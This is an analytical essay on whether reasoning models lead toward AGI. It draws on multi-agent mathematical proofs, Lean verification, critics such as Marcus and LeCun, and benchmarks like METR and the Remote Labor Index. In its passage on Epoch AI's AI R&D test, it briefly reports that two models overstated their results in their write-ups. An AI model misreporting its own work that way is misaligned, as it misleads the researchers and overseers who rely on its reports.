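By September 2026, teams of agents were doing mathematics much harder than puzzles. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of agents settled a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for some 90 years. The agents proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in finite time. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one, and that OpenAI denies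 this.

About 10,000 agents worked at once, using an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code and read a stored copy of the web. OpenAI gave separate groups different versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that breakdowns can't happen and others that they can. A team of nearly 100 agents first solved the same kind of problem for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. The staff also used a coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The proof took 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens, and OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

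According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and Claude has since rewritten a simplified version of it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that this took dozens of agents 11 days and about six billion output tokens. A human-led project with the same aim has five years of funding, according to *Prove2Me* (2026).

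A proof checker like Lean can keep errors from accumulating in a long chain of reasoning. Anthropic's finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If a model had a 99% chance of proving each one correctly and nothing checked its work, the chance that all were correct would be about one in $10^{129}$. If Lean rejects every faulty proof and the model tries again, the model needs only about 300 extra attempts in total. Lean also removes the limit that an imperfect verifier places on the gains from repeated sampling. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that its statement matched the one in Lean's main library.

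Checking each step wasn't enough to finish the project, though. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what others had done and stopped working together. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of which smaller statements each statement depends on. An agent could look up what was ready to prove without remembering the whole project. A researcher also stepped in occasionally to set priorities.

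In November, Anthropic repeated the work without the platform or the researcher's steering. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours with a third of the first run's output tokens. They coordinated through an ordinary shared database, where they claimed tasks and left notes. Some of the improvement probably comes from a newer model, but Anthropic also did much of the work of dividing up the problem by supplying 60 statements to prove (including the final theorem), a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run.

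### What remains for the chain of thought

Lean can reject a wrong step but doesn't propose the next one. In both projects, models chose which lemma to try, which definition to use and when to abandon an approach. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each, more than ten times what fits into GPT-6 Astra's context window. They sent 2.7 million messages, one for every 48,000 tokens, so most of the writing was probably each agent's own reasoning and code. Long stretches of it had to be good enough to use.

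OpenAI describes the Lean version as a separate job, which took Astra another 17 hours after the agents had found the proof. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents also used Lean while looking for the proof. If they didn't, their own reasoning and their checks on one another were enough to keep a difficult argument correct. Anthropic has observed that Claude, when looking for new results, often writes parts of a proof in Lean to test its ideas before it has the whole argument.

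Neither company has published a comparison with a single agent that had the same total budget, or with agents that couldn't write out their reasoning. We therefore can't tell how much of the success came from longer thinking and how much from trying many approaches at once. The 10,000 agents would have needed about 100 years if they had worked one after another at the same speed. Many of them must have explored ideas that led nowhere, so the chain of reasoning behind the final proof may be much shorter than that total suggests.

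These results show that a model that fails on a long exact task in a single chain can still contribute to much longer work, contrary to one reading of the puzzle experiments. They don't show that a single chain has become reliable at any length, because the designers deliberately built these systems to avoid needing one.

### Should tools count?

Shojaee and colleagues wanted to measure how well a model carries out exact steps itself, which is why they compare giving a model tools to letting a student use software in an exam. They also point out that following a given procedure should take much less computation than inventing one, so a model that can't even follow the procedure has a real weakness.

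The objection holds for a single chain of thought. It also matters in practice, because many tasks have no program that solves them and no reliable check on each step, so the model has to rely on its own reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues mention the lack of exact checks in less structured fields as a limitation of their puzzles, and it limits the remedies in this section too.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan reply that the experiments measured an "agentic gap", meaning that the models failed because they could only write text, not act. On this view, a test without tools measures a restricted system that few people use for such work. Meyerson and colleagues accept part of each position. They agree that a short program solves the Tower of Hanoi, but they kept the puzzle to test whether language models can carry out long tasks step by step. MAKER used no program to choose the moves, and its success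 shows that a model can apply a given strategy reliably when each step gets a fresh prompt and several votes.

The comparison with an exam also makes the boundary between a model and its tools seem clearer than it is. A chain of thought is already a record outside the network, which takes it as input at each step. Malach and colleagues, who also work at Apple, treat written thoughts and tool calls as parts of one procedure and ask what that procedure can compute.

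Later models have largely resolved Shojaee and colleagues' doubt about whether such models could write complex code. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into processor instructions. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. The Fermat proof was 13 million lines long. In both cases, the agents could run their code to check whether it worked, so they didn't have to get every step right the first time.

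## From the limits to conclusions about AGI

Set out in steps, the sceptical argument about AGI has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Written reasoning has a ceiling. Past some difficulty, accuracy collapses and more thinking doesn't restore it.
2. More scale and more training won't lift the ceiling.
3. AGI needs abilities that lie above the ceiling.
4. So reasoning models are not a step toward AGI.

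Gary Marcus comes closest to defending all of it. After the Apple paper appeared, he wrote in Communications of the ACM that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. If a billion-dollar system can't do the same, he argued, the chances of such models reaching AGI "seem truly remote". His underlying reason is one he has argued since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it.

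### A ceiling that moves

The first premise is well supported for a single chain of thought on long, exact tasks without tools. It fails for systems built around a model, since MAKER made a million correct Tower of Hanoi moves with a small model that was not trained for reasoning.

The second premise has two possible readings. If it means that a particular ceiling stays where it is, the evidence is against it, because GPT-5 Pro got much further on the puzzles than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out the same year. If it means that every future model will still fail at some size, it is probably true, because any error rate above zero eventually ruins a long enough chain, but this is also true of people. The third premise then has to say that AGI needs something above every ceiling the method could ever reach, and no experiment has tested that. The argument looks strong only if "the ceiling"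 means different things in the second and third premises.

Yann LeCun takes a strong position against reaching AGI by further training language models. *Why LLMs will never get us to AGI* (Kim, 2025) quotes him as saying that the plan to train them on more synthetic data, hire thousands of people to teach them and invent new tweaks to reinforcement learning is "just never going to work".

He no longer bases this view mainly on errors that build up from token to token. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he argued that planning requires a world model, which predicts the state of the world after an action. Such a model would have to learn from video, audio and other noisy data as well as text. The puzzle results do little to support this argument, so it is not much weaker when newer models solve the puzzles.

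*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) makes the most systematic case for lasting limits. The survey sorts failures into three types: fundamental failures, failures specific to one kind of application, and robustness failures, where a small change of wording changes the answer. It defines fundamental failures as usually intrinsic to the architecture, but it also traces many of them to how developers train the models, which is a very different kind of limit.

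One of its examples is the reversal curse. A model trained on the sentence "A is B" often can't infer that B is A, so it may know who a person's mother is without being able to name the mother's child. Song and colleagues call this fundamental, but they also report that it doesn't affect BERT, a transformer that learns by filling gaps using the words on both sides. Adding reversed or rearranged text to the training data also helps, so this looks like a limit of training. One study in the survey argues that scale alone can't remove it, because most facts appear too rarely in ordinary text, so more of the same data may not help.

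Peiyang Song, a co-author, told Live Science that "scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures". He may well be right, but developers don't rely on scale alone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, less than public estimates had assumed. The second premise would block the route to AGI only if it also ruled out new training methods, and nobody has shown that it does. LeCun's "never" is a prediction about methods that don't exist yet.

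### People and eight disks

Marcus himself raises the best-known objection to the third premise, which is that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. If those people have general intelligence, then general intelligence can't require solving that puzzle.

He replies that AGI should combine human adaptiveness with the reliability of computers, so it shouldn't fail to carry the one just because people sometimes do. He also argues that people fail because they lack memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a model with gigabytes of it.

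The second reply confuses two kinds of memory. Most of those gigabytes hold the network's parameters. The model can look up any move it has written, but unless it also writes down the positions, it has to work out from the moves where each disk is now. A person with a wooden puzzle can see the disks, but the model in Apple's main experiment had no puzzle to look at, so the fair comparison is with a person who dictates 255 moves from memory. Marcus gives no figures for how often people succeed at either task.

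His first reply changes the definition of AGI. If AGI means a system that can do most intellectual work a person can do, it doesn't have to list 255 moves without help, because no job requires that. If it means people's abilities plus a computer's reliability, it does have to solve the puzzle, but it can do so by writing and running a correct ten-line program. Marcus anticipates this and says that models didn't use code reliably either. That was a reasonable complaint in mid-2025, but it concerns how well models write programs, which has improved a great deal since.

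Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author of the Apple paper, gave Marcus a different answer. He said the group never claimed that people have no limits. Its point was that the models failed even when they were given the algorithm and only had to follow it, and that the models' thoughts show that "their process is not logical and intelligent".

This is a better argument because it concerns how the models fail. A tired or careless person makes more mistakes as the list of moves gets longer, but has no reason to make the first one earlier when the stack is taller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10. Still, this odd way of failing matters for AGI only if it also appears in work that people need done, and a puzzle can't establish that. The third premise is worth keeping only for tasks with hundreds of dependent steps where no program can take over and no check catches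 a mistake.

### Insufficient or irrelevant

Even if all three premises were true, it wouldn't follow that reasoning models are no step toward AGI, only that they won't become AGI on their own. A reasoning model could still end up as one part of a larger system, or help researchers build its successor. The critics disagree among themselves about this.

| Critic | On language models | What is missing |
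|---|---|---|
| Marcus | not "a direct route" to a beneficial AGI | neural networks that work better with symbols |
| LeCun | a dead end for human-level intelligence | models that predict the effects of actions |
| Song | "clearly part of the AGI picture" | new architectures, world models, structured reasoning, interaction with the physical world |
| Federico Nanni, Alan Turing Institute | transformers have reached their limits | not specified |

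Song and Nanni gave these views in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*. Song thinks these models are a step toward AGI, though the article's headline was about reasoning failures holding AI back from human-level intelligence. Marcus doesn't think neural networks are finished, and in the same 2025 article he expected language models to stay useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least a decade.

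Only LeCun's view supports the conclusion as it stands, and it needs an extra premise about opportunity cost. In the Brown lecture, he pointed out that hundreds of billions of dollars depend on language models reaching human-level intelligence. If that money and the researchers it pays for would otherwise have gone into world models, language models could delay AGI even while they improve. But the investment also pays for chips and training methods that other approaches can use, so its overall effect could be to delay AGI or to bring it sooner.

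### The case from the laboratories

The companies that build reasoning models argue mainly from trends. In its o1 announcement, OpenAI showed rising accuracy curves and predicted new uses in science, mathematics and programming. This prediction is much weaker than the claim that longer thinking leads to AGI. Adam Brown, a physicist and Google researcher, defended the potential of the current architecture in a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder.

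By November 2026, Anthropic had said in its amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. Under the policy, either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet the threshold. Anthropic based its claim on its "overall rate of progress" and its expectations for future models, and said it had not relied on observations of current ones. A company selling shares has reason to sound optimistic, though it also faces legal liability for misleading investors.

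Reasoning models could also be a "step toward AGI" by helping researchers find a better method. Even if written reasoning has a limit that present training can't raise, a model within that limit could still run experiments, write code and test ideas for those researchers. The second premise could therefore be true of today's methods even if reasoning models help to replace them.

### What the critics said after the proofs

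Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on October 6, 2026, each solving a well-known open problem. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had obtained with an unreleased Claude model. According to Häggström, this greatly surprised Marcus, among others.

Marcus's first response was more open than his 2025 article. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system behind the October results "could be a legitimate step toward AGI" or could have "no generality whatsoever". He complained that outsiders couldn't tell which, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the architecture, the procedure or the failure rate. The complaint was fair, since a list of solved problems is compatible with a success rate of one in two or one in a thousand,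 and those rates would suggest very different things about the model.

Marcus (2026) was more definite about the Riemann proof in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*. He called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but listed reasons not to expect much beyond mathematics. Alpöge had guided the model for months. The proof runs to 250,000 pages and, as far as Marcus knew, introduced no new technique. It also depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that has no counterpart in medicine, business or robotics. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess, which led to little outside chess.

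The model's need for a human guide shows that it isn't AGI, as Marcus says, but is irrelevant to whether it is a step toward AGI. The Deep Blue comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas publicly available Claude models also write software and design products. His point about Lean is the important one, because few other fields have a checker that is as easy to run and as strict. The Olympiad results show that models don't always need Lean, although Olympiad proofs are still either sound or unsound.

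Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, drew the opposite lesson from the same fact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he fears includes making better AI. He adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035.

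Both men therefore treat testability as the key factor, but they disagree about how much valuable work is testable and whether skill on testable tasks carries over to untestable ones.

LeCun has changed his position less, though he now makes exceptions. At a press event in Seoul on October 12, he said that current AI reproduces accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean outlet iNews24. The exception is considerable because developers have used reinforcement learning with automatic checks most in those two fields. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he also said AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training.

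After the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, said that superintelligence was coming and argued against handing society over to it. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is "a funny sort of superintelligence" (translated from the French in Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*). Driverless taxis exist, but their makers built and trained them for driving, so they don't show that a reasoning model could learn to drive.

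### Measuring generality

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how long a task AI can complete. METR has skilled people do each task and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, most of which a program can score. For each model, METR fits a curve equivalent to

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off. Take a model with a horizon of eight hours and a $\beta$ of 1, which is within the range that METR's published results imply.

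| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace someone for a working day. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear goals. The people METR timed were also new to each task, and an employee who knows the code would often be faster.

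METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up likely comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If the estimate is right, reasoning models are already a step toward AGI because they help build later models, provided that the work they speed up leads there.

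The Remote Labor Index comes closer to Marcus's question, because no proof checker can grade its tasks. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. People judge whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

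A sixteenfold rise in 13 months would be unlikely if recent progress were confined to mathematics. But training on mathematics may not have caused the rise, since developers also train models on many other kinds of work. In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 but only about 21% on the index, which suggests that a model can be strong at mathematics and still fail most of these projects. The index also leaves out much of what a job involves, because each project comes with a finished brief and the agent doesn't have to deal with a client who changes their mind.

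*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try.

The fall comes from questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time, since questions it never gets right count as wrong under either rule. If a model had a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its mistakes were independent, it would be right five times out of five on 86% of them. This inconsistency fits Marcus's complaint about reliability better than the puzzles do, because the questions take few steps and people don't find them hard. The exam probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions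 in general, because its questions were developed from known failures.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tests the ability that Yudkowsky worries about. Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed, which the models hadn't seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

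A training method can be tested by training a model with it and measuring the result, so testability alone wasn't enough for models to succeed. A likely reason is that each test takes time and money and gives a noisy result, whereas Lean checks each line of a proof exactly within seconds. Models that find hundreds of theorems by trying many approaches may do much worse when they can run only a few dozen trials. Epoch studied one research problem, so the result doesn't show how often models would succeed at others, but it is evidence against a quick jump from proving theorems to doing AI research alone. It doesn't contradict METR's finding, because models can save researchers a lot of work without coming up with the main idea.

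### Failures outside the chain of thought

Many of the failures that critics cite against AGI have little to do with the length of a chain of thought. Raising the limit on that length therefore wouldn't remove them, and the limit isn't evidence that they are permanent.

| Failure | Likely source | Would better written reasoning help? |
|---|---|---|
| losing track of disks in a long list of moves | chain of thought | yes, as would code or smaller steps |
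| failing to combine two facts that the model knows | a single pass through the network | yes |
| miscounting overlapping shapes in a picture | vision | a little |
| using an old value after the text has updated it | memory | sometimes |
| planning an action that a robot can't carry out | lack of physical experience | a little, mostly with feedback |
| repeating last month's mistake on the same job | no lasting learning | no |

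On Humanity's First Exam, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on those questions than on text questions. A model can recheck a calculation in its chain of thought, but if it misread the picture, every step starts from that error. According to Song and colleagues, models make such errors partly because they rely on the accompanying text or on familiar scenes instead of looking, and partly because they have trouble keeping the features of several objects apart. Better image processing or a tool that enlarges part of the picture seems more promising than more tokens.

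Memory failures depend partly on what a model writes down as it reasons. The survey describes proactive interference, in which earlier information disrupts recall of a later update, and reports that it affects language models far more than people. If a text gives someone's blood pressure at 20 successive visits, a model asked for the latest reading may return an old one. The context window already holds all 20 numbers, so a larger window wouldn't help. Writing out the current value after each update might help, as it does in the five-object shuffle.

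Learning on the job is a different problem, because a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Whatever it works out in one session is lost afterwards unless the software saves it. Someone who has been in a job for six months knows which customers complain and which parts of the code break. Developers give agents notes and shared databases to keep this kind of knowledge, and these were enough to coordinate 1,000 agents on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Notes work well for facts and decisions, but probably less well for skills, which people pick up by practice and often can't write down.

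The survey suggests that models lack some basic abilities because they learn passively from text, while people learn by pursuing goals in the world. This describes pretraining better than reinforcement learning, in which models learn by practice. However, that practice ends before the model is released.

Song and colleagues attribute robots' planning errors partly to the way language models write plans one step at a time, without a mechanism for noticing earlier mistakes. Feedback from the surroundings reduces these errors considerably, which again suggests that the limit lies as much in the system around the model as in the model itself. Spatial judgement and knowledge of what one can do with an object remain weak, according to the survey, and LeCun's world models are an attempt to supply them. Whether AGI needs these abilities depends partly on its definition. If AGI is defined by intellectual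 work, a robot's failure to load a dishwasher counts against it only if the same gap also hurts work such as designing a machine or planning a laboratory experiment.
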